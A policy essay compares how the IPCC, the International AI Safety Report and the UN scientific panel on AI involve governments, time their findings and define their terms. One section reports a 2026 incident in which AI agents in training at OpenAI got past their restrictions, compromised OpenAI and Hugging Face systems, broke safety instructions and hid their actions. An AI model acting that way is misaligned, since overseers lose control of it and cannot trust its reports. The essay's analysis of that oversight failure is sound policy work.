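The session in Berlin is the best-known case of governments removing material from the scientists' draft. The draft sorted countries into four income groups and showed how much each group had contributed to the growth in emissions. Most of the recent growth came from the developing world, especially China. The Center for American Progress compared a leaked draft with the final summary and found that governments had removed the income groups from the text and the figures.

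Developing countries feared that the graphs would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the burden of climate action, according to press reports that The Third Pole quoted. Rich countries, including the United States, objected mainly to language that might have implied large payments to poorer countries. Carbon Brief explained at the time that the issue was sensitive because industrialised countries had contributed most to emissions since the industrial revolution, but emissions from emerging economies had risen fast in the previous decade.

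The way countries are grouped affects what the data appear to show, so this is more than a fight between science and politics. Suppose emissions rise from 900 to 1,000 million tonnes a year in a rich country of 100 million people, and from 2,000 to 5,000 million tonnes in a middle-income country of a billion people. The second country accounts for 97% of the growth but emits 5 tonnes per person, compared with 10 in the first. A summary that gave only one of these facts would favour one side of a negotiation. One reviewer of the draft made this point in comments that the IPCC has published, and asked for historical emissions per person to appear as well.

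The request was fair, and the obvious way to meet it was to print both comparisons. Governments instead removed the one they had. The evidence remained public because governments can't cut the chapters or the longer technical summary, as the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* points out. But far more officials read the Summary for Policymakers than the chapters. Space Daily (2014) reported that some IPCC scientists complained of excessive political intrusion.

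Authors can sometimes save a finding that powerful governments dislike. The year before, another IPCC working group had included a "carbon budget", which relates warming to the total carbon dioxide that humans have emitted. *Changing climate change* recounts how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed it. The authors had expected opposition because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared their chapter's text with that in mind. The budget was among the last things the delegates approved.

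A similar dispute could arise over AI. Suppose a panel drew a chart showing which countries' companies release the models that criminals misuse most. The governments of those countries might reasonably object that the chart ignored how many people use each model. If governments had to approve the report line by line, they could also have the chart removed.

### "Welcome" or "note"

In October 2018, governments meeting in South Korea approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. The Paris conference had asked for the report. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, most countries wanted to "welcome" it. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The United States argued that welcoming the report would imply endorsing it. The talks work by consensus, so the committee in charge dropped the passage. In the conference's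 final decision, governments welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

This was partly a success for the approval procedure. None of the four governments needed to argue that a particular sentence was false, and trying to would have been embarrassing after they had approved the summary. But they then refused to give the text any standing in the negotiation where it mattered, so having a say in a report's wording evidently doesn't guarantee that a government will want to use it.

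The UN Panel will face the same problem if governments discuss whether to mention its report in the "common understandings" due from the second Dialogue. Governments have not approved any of the report's text, so those that dislike a finding can dispute the finding itself as well as the verb used to mention the report.

### Governments' hold on the timetable and the money

Governments can influence the IPCC without changing the text of its reports, because they also decide when it publishes and how much it can spend. By October 2026, they had failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when to publish the three main reports of the next assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). One group of governments wants all three in time for the next global stocktake of climate action, which ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in asking for the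 reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come later.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. In *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, Bomzan (2026) described the earlier schedule as unprecedentedly compressed, since the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025 and the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. A rushed review is hardest on countries with few experts. But a delay would also keep inconvenient findings out of the stocktake, which some oil producers may welcome. Developing countries also disagree among themselves about waiting, and a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the repeated delays a "travesty".

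On 4 December 2026, governments agreed on the IPCC's budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable for AR7, its seventh assessment, until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a delay have probably got one by not agreeing to a timetable. Robert Vautard, a working-group co-chair, said that the work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

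The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving both the IPCC and IPBES, although its delegates had helped approve IPCC summaries for more than thirty years. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that the decision had put the IPCC's budget under heavy pressure by March.

### Three ways to involve governments

The UN could have given governments more influence over its AI panel. Under the first full draft of the resolution, from March 2025, the Secretary-General would have appointed a committee of 20 experts, and the General Assembly would have elected a separate advisory committee of 40 people serving in a personal capacity.

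In his commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke recalls that countries disagreed over the Panel's independence from governments. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and what he calls a "tenuous link", through which governments would give guidance on the Panel's administration and governance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, nobody was asking for line-by-line approval, and the developing countries wanted much less influence than governments already have at the IPCC.

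The split makes sense because a government with its own AI institute can check the Panel's work and reach its members informally. A government without one would have gained more from an official channel.

The Safety Report is a compromise between the two models. Governments nominate advisers, who comment on drafts. The UK government describes their role as advising the chair, who decides with his writers what to print. Advisers can also have a dissent noted, so a government can object publicly but cannot remove text. Governments can also decline to back the report, as the United States reportedly did with the second one in February 2026, after having a place among the advisers to the first.

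| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Scientists whom governments have elected, mostly from government nominations | The UK chose the chair, and invited governments nominate the advisers | The Secretary-General recommends a list, and the General Assembly appoints it |
| What governments can do to the text | Change or delete any sentence of the summary, if all agree | Comment on drafts and have a dissent noted | Nothing before publication |
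| What the design gains | Governments seldom dispute the findings later | Authors hear objections early, and no government has a veto | No government can remove a finding or hold up the report |
| What it loses | Sensitive findings can vanish, and a few states can cause long delays | Most countries have no adviser, and a government can simply withhold its support | Governments have less reason to read the report or defend it |

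### Does independence lead to neglect?

The last cell of the table contains the main argument against the UN's choice. Officials who review a draft have to study it, discuss it with other ministries and decide what their government thinks, so by publication they understand the report and have some stake in it. If nobody in a government has done this work, ministers can treat the report as one more document from abroad and ignore it without consequence. Hughes and colleagues make a version of this argument and quote the IPCC's first chairman, who said that many countries "simply do not trust assessments" in which their own scientists and policymakers have had no part.

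The most detailed design based on this argument came from Oxford while the resolution was still under negotiation. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that the General Assembly elect 40 member states to a council for three years. The council would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government. Four working groups would report to the committee, and each could include up to three people with industry ties.

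The experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A state that lost the vote could add a footnote saying it disagreed. The council would also approve the finished report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. The proposal models its council on the 36-state governing body of the UN's civil aviation agency and the 35-state governing body of its atomic energy agency.

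This design would solve the Berlin problem. At the IPCC, a few determined governments can get a passage deleted because everyone else wants to finish. In the Oxford design, they would need 27 of 40 votes to do that, and a lone objector's dissent would go in a footnote.

The Oxford rule would create two other problems. The first is that 27 governments could overrule the experts, and the proposal sets no scientific test for their amendments. IPCC authors, by contrast, can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence in their chapters. A majority of that size is plausible. The developing countries' bloc has 134 of the UN's 193 members, so it would hold about 28 seats on a council that mirrored the whole membership. The bloc is often divided, but it might unite on a question such as whether safety rules hold back development. The second problem is that 14 states could block the entire report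 by refusing to approve it. Morse and colleagues could fix both fairly easily by requiring amendments to agree with the underlying evidence and by publishing the experts' version if the council failed to approve it.

There is also less evidence for the argument from neglect than its supporters suggest. British delegates have approved every IPCC summary, yet UK members of parliament underestimate how urgently global emissions must peak, according to the 2025 paper *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*. Members of parliament don't attend approval sessions, so the finding isn't a criticism of the delegates, but it suggests that ownership of the summaries may not spread far beyond the officials who do attend.

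The ozone panels are a better reason for doubt. Governments relied on those reports without negotiating the text, and they had a stake in the answers because they had asked the questions and had decisions to make. This suggests that governments' involvement matters more at the beginning of an assessment than at the end. Kari De Pryck, one of the researchers whom Hughes and colleagues consulted, made a similar suggestion about the planned panel on antimicrobial resistance. Participants in the discussions thought that approving the outline and reviewing the drafts might be enough to gain governments' support, and De Pryck noted that authors could then keep the final say over the text.

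The UN Panel could do something like this without a new resolution. It could publish the outline of its next report, ask governments which questions they need answered, and invite comments on a draft from governments and outside experts. If the Panel's members decided what to change and published the comments, a government that wanted a finding removed would have to give its reasons in public. The IPCC normally gives governments eight weeks to comment on a draft. The Panel might have to allow less, because a report is due before the Dialogue in early May 2027.

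### Who speaks for poorer countries?

Involving governments adds legitimacy only for the governments that can take part. All 195 IPCC member governments have the same rights, but Hughes and colleagues report that roughly 120 attend plenary sessions and only about 40 play an active part in decisions and approvals. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active, so rich countries do not simply dominate poor ones. The less active majority consists largely of states with small delegations and few specialists at home, and their approval of a summary means only that they did not object to it.

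Some obstacles to participation are practical. The IPCC has a trust fund that pays for delegates from developing countries to travel, but approval sessions often overrun, and delegates on fixed tickets may have to leave before the end. The hardest passages are usually settled last, so delegates who can't afford to stay may miss those decisions.

For authors, the difficulties start much earlier, at nomination. In most countries, an official known as the focal point collects nominations for the IPCC. For the 2007 assessment, only half of the focal points in developing countries sent any, compared with more than 90% in developed countries. Some scientists complained that their focal point did not know who the relevant experts were or put politics ahead of qualifications. Authors from developing countries often lacked access to journals or a reliable internet connection. The IPCC does not pay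 its authors, and some from developing countries dropped out as the work mounted up, though their names stayed on the chapters.

The IPCC has tried to help by providing library access, training and assistants for chapter teams, and its latest completed assessment had its most diverse authorship so far. But authors' nationalities are a poor measure of who shaped a text. Yulia Yamineva, a researcher who took part in the study, concluded that inclusive access does not necessarily lead to inclusive participation.

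The UN Panel avoided the problem with focal points by letting scientists apply directly. Its small size also helps, since one member in 40 is easier to hear than one in several hundred. It may still have the other problems, because members work mostly online, which is much easier for a professor with assistants and a fast connection than for one without. The Panel could check by recording, for each region, how many meetings members attended and how many sections they drafted. If the figures were badly uneven, money for research assistants would probably help more than another seat.

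A scientist from Kenya or Bangladesh also doesn't represent that country's government, and is not supposed to. Such members can point out that a draft ignores conditions in their region, but they can't tell the Panel what their health ministry needs to know or make the ministry read the answer. The "tenuous link" that developing countries asked for might have done that. Without it, governments' main official opportunity to tell the Panel what they need is the two meetings a year at which they may question the Co-Chairs, and small missions to the UN will need help to prepare for them.

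### When the leading AI power says no

The American objection weakens the Panel's evidence less than one might expect, because the Panel reviews published research, and American universities and companies will go on publishing whatever their government thinks of the UN. American scientists can also serve in a personal capacity. Other governments may find the report useful because many of them depend on American models and have little influence over the companies that make them. For example, a ministry in Nairobi deciding whether to put a chatbot into clinics needs to know how often such systems give dangerous advice, and it can act on the answer without US approval.

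Companies may also be affected. If enough countries asked for the same safety evidence before buying a model, American developers would have a commercial reason to supply it.

The loss is greater for international agreements. Any deal to limit the most dangerous uses of AI would need both the United States and China, and shared facts are of little use to negotiators if one side says the body that produced them should not exist. China voted for the Panel, which makes it easier for American critics to portray the Panel as a rival's project. Line-by-line approval would not have solved this problem. The United States could have tried to delete findings it disliked, and the IPCC's experience suggests that it might still have left.

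The Panel can still keep its findings usable for a future American government, or for American officials who want the evidence without the UN's name on it. It would need to cite sources these readers can check and avoid recommendations about the UN's own role, such as its first report's passage on a UN-based platform. It can't replace what only the American government could provide, above all the unpublished results of that government's tests of advanced models.

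## Whether findings arrive in time to be used

A government can accept the UN Panel, trust its findings and still make no use of them, because it has already decided. To be relevant, a finding has to address a decision that somebody is about to make. Suppose a health ministry must decide in March whether hospitals may let AI agents edit patients' records. A February report on how often such agents make mistakes would be relevant. The same report in May would be too late for that decision, and a February report on AI and jobs would be irrelevant to it.

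The Panel released its first report with little time for officials to use it before the Global Dialogue. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) dates the release to Wednesday 1 July, and the Dialogue opened in Geneva the following Monday. That left officials two full working days, which is long enough to read 45 pages but hardly long enough to get comments from specialists at home and work them into a minister's speech. The short gap is forgivable in a panel that first met in March, but for the Dialogue of May 2027, publishing in early April would probably do more for the report's relevance than another month of drafting.

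### The evidence dilemma

Good timing is unusually hard with AI because of the evidence dilemma, in which governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late to act. The Safety Report, from which the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI borrowed the idea, states that acting early may entrench measures that don't work and that waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Panel's executive summary gives only the danger of waiting, though the Panel concedes in a later section that governments acting now would do so with "insufficient scientific grounding".

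UN India's *AI explained*, a plain-language guide to the report, says the technology may have moved on by the time there is enough evidence, which is a slightly different problem. In the Panel's version, the evidence is right but comes after the damage, as when half the country's clinics already depend on a medical chatbot by the time studies show it is unsafe. In UN India's version, the evidence describes a chatbot that nobody uses any more. Late evidence is a reason to act early, whereas outdated evidence is a reason to be wary of detailed rules at any time, since a rule written for this year's models may not fit next year's.

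The UN Secretary-General concluded that governments should not wait. He argued that the longer AI develops without common rules, the less influence governments and the public have over the results (UN News, 2026). This conclusion follows from the evidence dilemma only if waiting does more harm than a mistaken rule would, and the harm from a mistaken rule depends heavily on whether governments can repeal it.

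A simple example shows how much. A government sees a 20% chance that a new kind of AI agent is dangerous, and it expects good evidence in a year. If the agents are dangerous and unregulated, they will do 100 units of damage in that year. A rule would prevent the damage but costs 10 units a year. Over ten years, the expected costs are:

- 28 if the government acts now and repeals the rule should the agents turn out to be safe (10 for the first year, plus a 20% chance of paying 90 more)
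- 38 if it waits a year and regulates only if the agents are dangerous (a 20% chance of losing 100 and then paying 90)
- 100 if it acts now with a rule that it can never repeal

With these numbers, if the government can repeal the rule, acting early beats waiting when the chance of danger is above 10%. If it can't, the chance has to be above about 53%. The figures are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds illustrates the main objection to acting on thin evidence, which is that rules are often hard to repeal. Companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to pay too, and auditors may come to depend on the rule for business.

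The Panel's own findings strengthen this objection. It counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. It says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about their effectiveness. A government that acts early may therefore be guessing about the remedy as well as the danger.

However, the objection applies much more to some measures than to others. A duty to report serious incidents imposes a fairly small burden and produces evidence that governments lack. Detailed technical requirements are riskier, though lawmakers can make them easier to change. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but it lets the European Commission adjust that threshold. Waiting can also have irreversible results, because nobody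 can recall a model once its weights are public. So the case for acting early is strong for measures that gather information or prevent something permanent, and weaker for others.

The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and it could help governments handle it, without recommending anything, by estimating when gaps in the evidence might be filled. Its July report lists the gaps but gives no such estimates. An official who knew that a large trial would report in six months could sensibly wait for it. If no study was under way, waiting would gain nothing.

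### What a faster cycle gives up

The Council on Foreign Relations commentary calls the IPCC and IPBES cycles "infamously long" but credits them with giving experts time to review drafts extensively.

| Publication | Interval | Review before publication | What the speed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Six to seven years for the full set of reports | Two rounds of expert review, comments from governments, line-by-line approval | – |
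| IPBES assessment | About three years | Similar to the IPCC | Little review, but each assessment covers less |
| Safety Report, full edition | About a year | Comments from outside experts and from advisers whom governments nominate | Government approval, and time for repeated rounds of review |
| UN Panel, annual report | One year | Approval by the Panel's own members; no outside review of the first report | Outside review, unless the Panel arranges it |
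| Safety Report, update | Months | Less time for comment than a full edition | Breadth |
| UN Panel, thematic brief | When the Panel sees a need | Less scrutiny than an annual report | Outside scrutiny and, in the first case, editing |

A single IPCC report takes about as long as an IPBES assessment. The IPCC's seven-year cycle is longer because it covers several large reports and the gaps between them. For its current cycle, the IPCC chose authors in August 2025, and the faster of the disputed timetables would have them finish by the end of 2028. Shortening the process from seven years to three therefore need not reduce review much, but shortening it from three years to one would.

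A panel with a year could still fit in one proper round of outside review. If it gave reviewers eight weeks, as the IPCC does for governments, and took another eight to deal with their comments, it would have about eight months left for research and writing. It would lose the second round, in which reviewers can check whether the authors fixed the problems raised in the first. Authors don't always do so, as the error about the Himalayan glaciers showed. A panel with only one round therefore needs somebody, such as an outside review editor, to make sure the authors answer every comment.

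Even a year between editions proved too long for the Safety Report, so it published two short "Key Updates" between the editions of January 2025 and February 2026. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. This looks like a good compromise, because the full edition gets the wider review, while an update covers only what has changed and so has less to check. But someone who reads only the updates will get a lopsided picture, because they leave out subjects with little news.

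Whether a long cycle matters depends on how fast the findings change. In 1979 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. An official could safely have used a ten-year-old report for that estimate. By contrast, the UN Panel reported that the length of certain tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a figure will be too low by a factor of between 3 and 8 after one year, and by a factor of at least 35 after three. That trend may not last three years, but even a much slower one would make an IPBES-style cycle useless for this kind of number.

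### The brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The United Nations describes the Panel as "designed to move with the technology". Its first thematic brief is the best test so far of whether it does. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel released its brief on 21 September, less than three months after the episode ended.

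The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists its main sources as disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR, and wider research. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel drew two lessons. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. The graver one was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The Panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that humans could control more capable ones.

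The brief declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen, and adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Declining to estimate seems right, because one incident can show that something is possible but provides very little evidence of how often to expect it. The brief also makes no recommendations, but describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with dangerous failures, as options for governments to consider.

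The Panel kept to its non-prescriptive rule in the brief, but not quite in the publicity. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprinted UN News story, presented the brief as a call for action. The journalists had some basis for this, because the press release quotes a Panel member, Qinghua Lu, as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

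Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that the Panel issued its findings in an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have them during the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when presidents and ministers gather in New York. The press release also shows signs of haste, printing one of Lu's sentences twice in the same quotation. The Panel has promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones listed, so readers can see what changed. This is a reasonable way to publish quickly, as long as officials know they are reading a draft.

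The brief came out while the incident was still fresh, during High-Level Week, when the most senior people were in one place. But the week consists mostly of speeches and side meetings, and leaders had no decision about AI agents on the agenda. The Panel timed the brief to get their attention, which is easier than timing it for a decision and probably less useful.

A well-timed release also doesn't show that governments used the brief. Officials who mentioned the incident afterwards could have learned about it from the companies or from METR. Better evidence would be a government acting on something the Panel added, such as its finding that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. That finding bears on whether states should share incident reports. It would count as use if ministries drafting a scheme for sharing reports cited the brief, or if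 delegates questioned the Co-Chairs about it at the General Assembly. An evaluator should look for such evidence before the review of both bodies in September 2027.

In July the Panel had listed possible subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety, financial markets, and whether governance instruments work. The list was open-ended, and the first brief was on a subject not in it. A body meant to warn governments should be willing to change its plans like this, but the brief on governance instruments would most help a government facing the evidence dilemma, and it now has to wait. The Panel also said it was ready to take on tasks set by member states. If governments set it tasks, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did for the ozone technology panel, the Panel would at least know that somebody was waiting for the answer.

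### How well has the July report aged?

The *Preliminary Report* makes two statements specific enough to check against evidence from late 2026. The first is the doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that if this trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

METR, which made the estimate, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR published new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was now roughly 3.6 months. So "soon" meant less than five months, at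 least for the shorter end of the Panel's range, and the trend was slightly faster than the Panel had reported.

Specialists have had the same trouble. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few long tasks to test with. METR (2026) had disclosed in January that it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

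The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is also harder to interpret than it looks, because tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

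It is also unclear how closely these tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their internal research. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. METR staff also asked models to design new tests for AI and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

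The Panel did quite well here. It had written "certain software tasks" and warned that AI still struggled with complex projects. Both qualifications still held in November, when "days or weeks" was already out of date.

The second statement concerns AI's part in building its successors. In July the Panel wrote that developers were reportedly using AI to write 75% of their new code, and that "some forecasters" expected the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress. By November there was evidence that this was happening. METR had examined the AI company Anthropic from the inside. Its main conclusion, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase.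 METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that one of the company's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research. A minister who relied on the July report in November would have treated the acceleration as speculation.

Other findings held up much better. The Panel had warned that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. The Panel had also written that capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the METR update of 20 November, gave the same warning in its full title.

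Findings about mechanisms and about gaps in measurement therefore seem to last longer than findings about what models can do, partly because they depend on things that change slowly, such as companies' incentives to keep secrets. But the September brief's graver lesson is about current training methods, and a better method could make it obsolete. Some findings also last because they are vague. "Capabilities are outrunning measurement", for example, will be hard to refute for years. A panel could avoid being wrong by writing only such sentences, but officials also need numbers, even ones that will soon be out of date.

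The Panel can keep its numbers useful for longer by always giving their date and trend. Suppose its next report says that in April 2027 the leading agents had a time horizon of 80 hours, doubling every four to seven months. An official who reads this in September could estimate that the figure is now probably between 130 and 190 hours, before allowing for errors in the original measurement. The Panel could also keep a short list of such figures online and revise it every month or two, which would leave more room in the annual report for findings likely to hold until the next one.

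## Shared vocabulary as a result in its own right

An official who reads that AI agents have a time horizon of 80 hours can use the figure only if she knows what the term means. She can compare it with another country's figure only if both countries measured it in the same way. Common terms may therefore be worth having whatever governments go on to decide. A science-policy body can help to spread several sorts:

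- definitions, which settle what counts as an "AI incident" or an "AI agent"
- units of measurement, such as time horizons or the number of operations used to train a model
- categories of risk, such as misuse, malfunction and loss of control
- words for uncertainty, such as "likely" or "high confidence"

Governments can share all of these and still disagree about what to do, but they will at least be disagreeing about the same thing.

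Common terms help governments compare their rules. If two countries mean the same thing by "serious incident", a company can send both the same report. Common terms also make statistics comparable. Suppose one country counts every complaint about a chatbot and records 400 incidents, while another counts only deaths and serious injuries and records 12. These figures don't show which country has the bigger problem. Negotiators also need common terms to agree on numerical limits. A limit of 10²⁵ training operations means little if one side counts the operations later used to fine-tune the model and the other doesn't.

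In its written advice to the first Global Dialogue, the OECD argued that governments "need to use common terms and definitions as a foundation for cooperation". It warned that fragmented definitions raise companies' costs and make it harder to offer AI systems across borders. The OECD has an interest in this argument because it publishes definitions it would like others to adopt. But the history of acid rain gives the argument some independent support.

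### Critical loads

In 1985, about twenty members of the acid-rain convention agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels. The figure was simple but arbitrary and took no account of where the pollution landed. A tonne of sulphur does far more damage to thin Scandinavian soils than to soils rich in limestone, which neutralises the acid.

The alternative was the "critical load", roughly the amount of pollution that an ecosystem can absorb. In a 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides, governments defined it as the exposure below which "significant harmful effects on specified sensitive elements of the environment do not occur". They promised to base later cuts on it, although they did not yet have figures for most of Europe. National teams then used common methods to map the critical loads of their own forests, soils and lakes, and a centre in the Netherlands combined the results.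 Many governments therefore began negotiations with a map that their own scientists had helped to draw.

They also shared a model, RAINS, built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, which countries from both sides of the Cold War had founded. Given a plan for cutting emissions, RAINS estimated its cost, where the remaining sulphur would fall and where that sulphur would exceed the critical load. It could also find the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet an environmental target.

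Suppose one square of the map receives 30 kilograms of sulphur per hectare each year and its critical load is 10, a gap of 20. The negotiators' working target was to cut this gap by 60%, which here means reducing deposition by 12 kilograms, from 30 to 18. They also set each square's critical load to protect 95% of its ecosystems. Both percentages were political choices, but delegates could see what a different choice would cost and which forests it would leave exposed.

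The sulphur protocol signed in Oslo in 1994 gave each country its own target. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 87% by 2005, Britain by 80% by 2010, and Greece by only 4% by 2010, all from 1980 levels. An annex to the treaty gives the critical figure for each square of the map.

The vocabulary's effect on sulphur emissions is harder to estimate, because there were other reasons for emissions to fall. Critical loads may have helped persuade Britain, which had refused to join the 1985 agreement, to promise a cut of 80%. But a European directive of 1988 already required large cuts from its power stations, and its electricity companies were switching from coal to gas. In eastern Europe, heavy industry was collapsing. Several governments also promised smaller or later cuts than those calculated with the model.

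The effect on the form of the agreement is much clearer, because governments could not have based national targets on damage to ecosystems without a common measure of that damage. They used critical loads and RAINS again for a 1999 protocol on several pollutants, and the EU used RAINS to prepare national emission limits adopted in 2001. *Using Computer Models in International Negotiations* (1999), by Willemijn Tuinstra, Leen Hordijk and Markus Amann, traced the model's acceptance to long contact between modellers and negotiators. Hordijk and Amann had worked on RAINS, so they were hardly neutral, but governments' repeated use of the model is good evidence that they did accept it.

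AI has no equivalent of the critical load yet. One candidate is the most capable hacking agent that a typical hospital network can withstand, since it would relate what AI can do to how much a society can absorb. Testers could measure it in different countries with the same agents, and governments could then argue about how wide a safety margin they want.

### What readers hear in "very likely"

The IPCC has tried to standardise its words for uncertainty since its 2001 report. Under guidance that it adopted in 2010, its authors use the following scale:

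| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Calibrated language gives each word a stated range or standard. Authors rate their confidence on a separate scale from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. They can use this scale when they have no basis for a probability.

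The scale is also useful to authors. A team that wants to write "likely" has to ask whether it thinks the chance is at least two in three, and members who disagree can say by how much. The scale also makes a panel's record easier to check, because at least two-thirds of the outcomes it called "likely" should happen. But authors can misuse it. In its 2010 review of the IPCC, the InterAcademy Council found that some had expressed high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence behind them.

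The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested whether readers understand the words as the IPCC intends. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), they asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities that the authors had in mind. The volunteers' answers were too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%. Their views on climate change also affected their answers. Letting some volunteers consult the IPCC's table of meanings made little difference.

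A larger study by the same team and Michael Smithson, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), covered 10,792 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The pattern was much the same everywhere. Readers understood the terms better when the numbers appeared next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

Careless answers may account for part of the result. "Very likely" is near the top of the scale, so a careless answer can be far too low but not far too high, and this pulls the average towards the middle. But readers should have been about as careless in both versions, and putting the numbers in the sentence still helped. The participants were members of the public, and officials who work with IPCC reports may learn the scale. Ministers, journalists and voters mostly don't, and a misreading can matter. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean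 70% thinks there is a 30% chance that the flood won't come, when the IPCC means 10% at most.

A body can publish a vocabulary and print it in every report without its readers coming to share it. Explaining the words where they are used would take little effort, but the IPCC's summaries still mostly explain them in a footnote.

The July report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no glossary and no scale defining its terms for likelihood. For example, it says that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and a reader could take "may" to mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) had suggested that one of the Panel's working groups aim for an agreed definition of risk, and perhaps thresholds for judging it.

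A full set of probabilities would be premature for AI because nobody has a sound way to calculate them for many of the worst outcomes. The confidence scale would suit the Panel better. It could assign "high confidence" to the finding that most countries lack the expertise to assess advanced models, and "low confidence" to the Panel's claims about the long-term course of AI. At present the Panel states both in much the same tone.

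### New terms and vague ones

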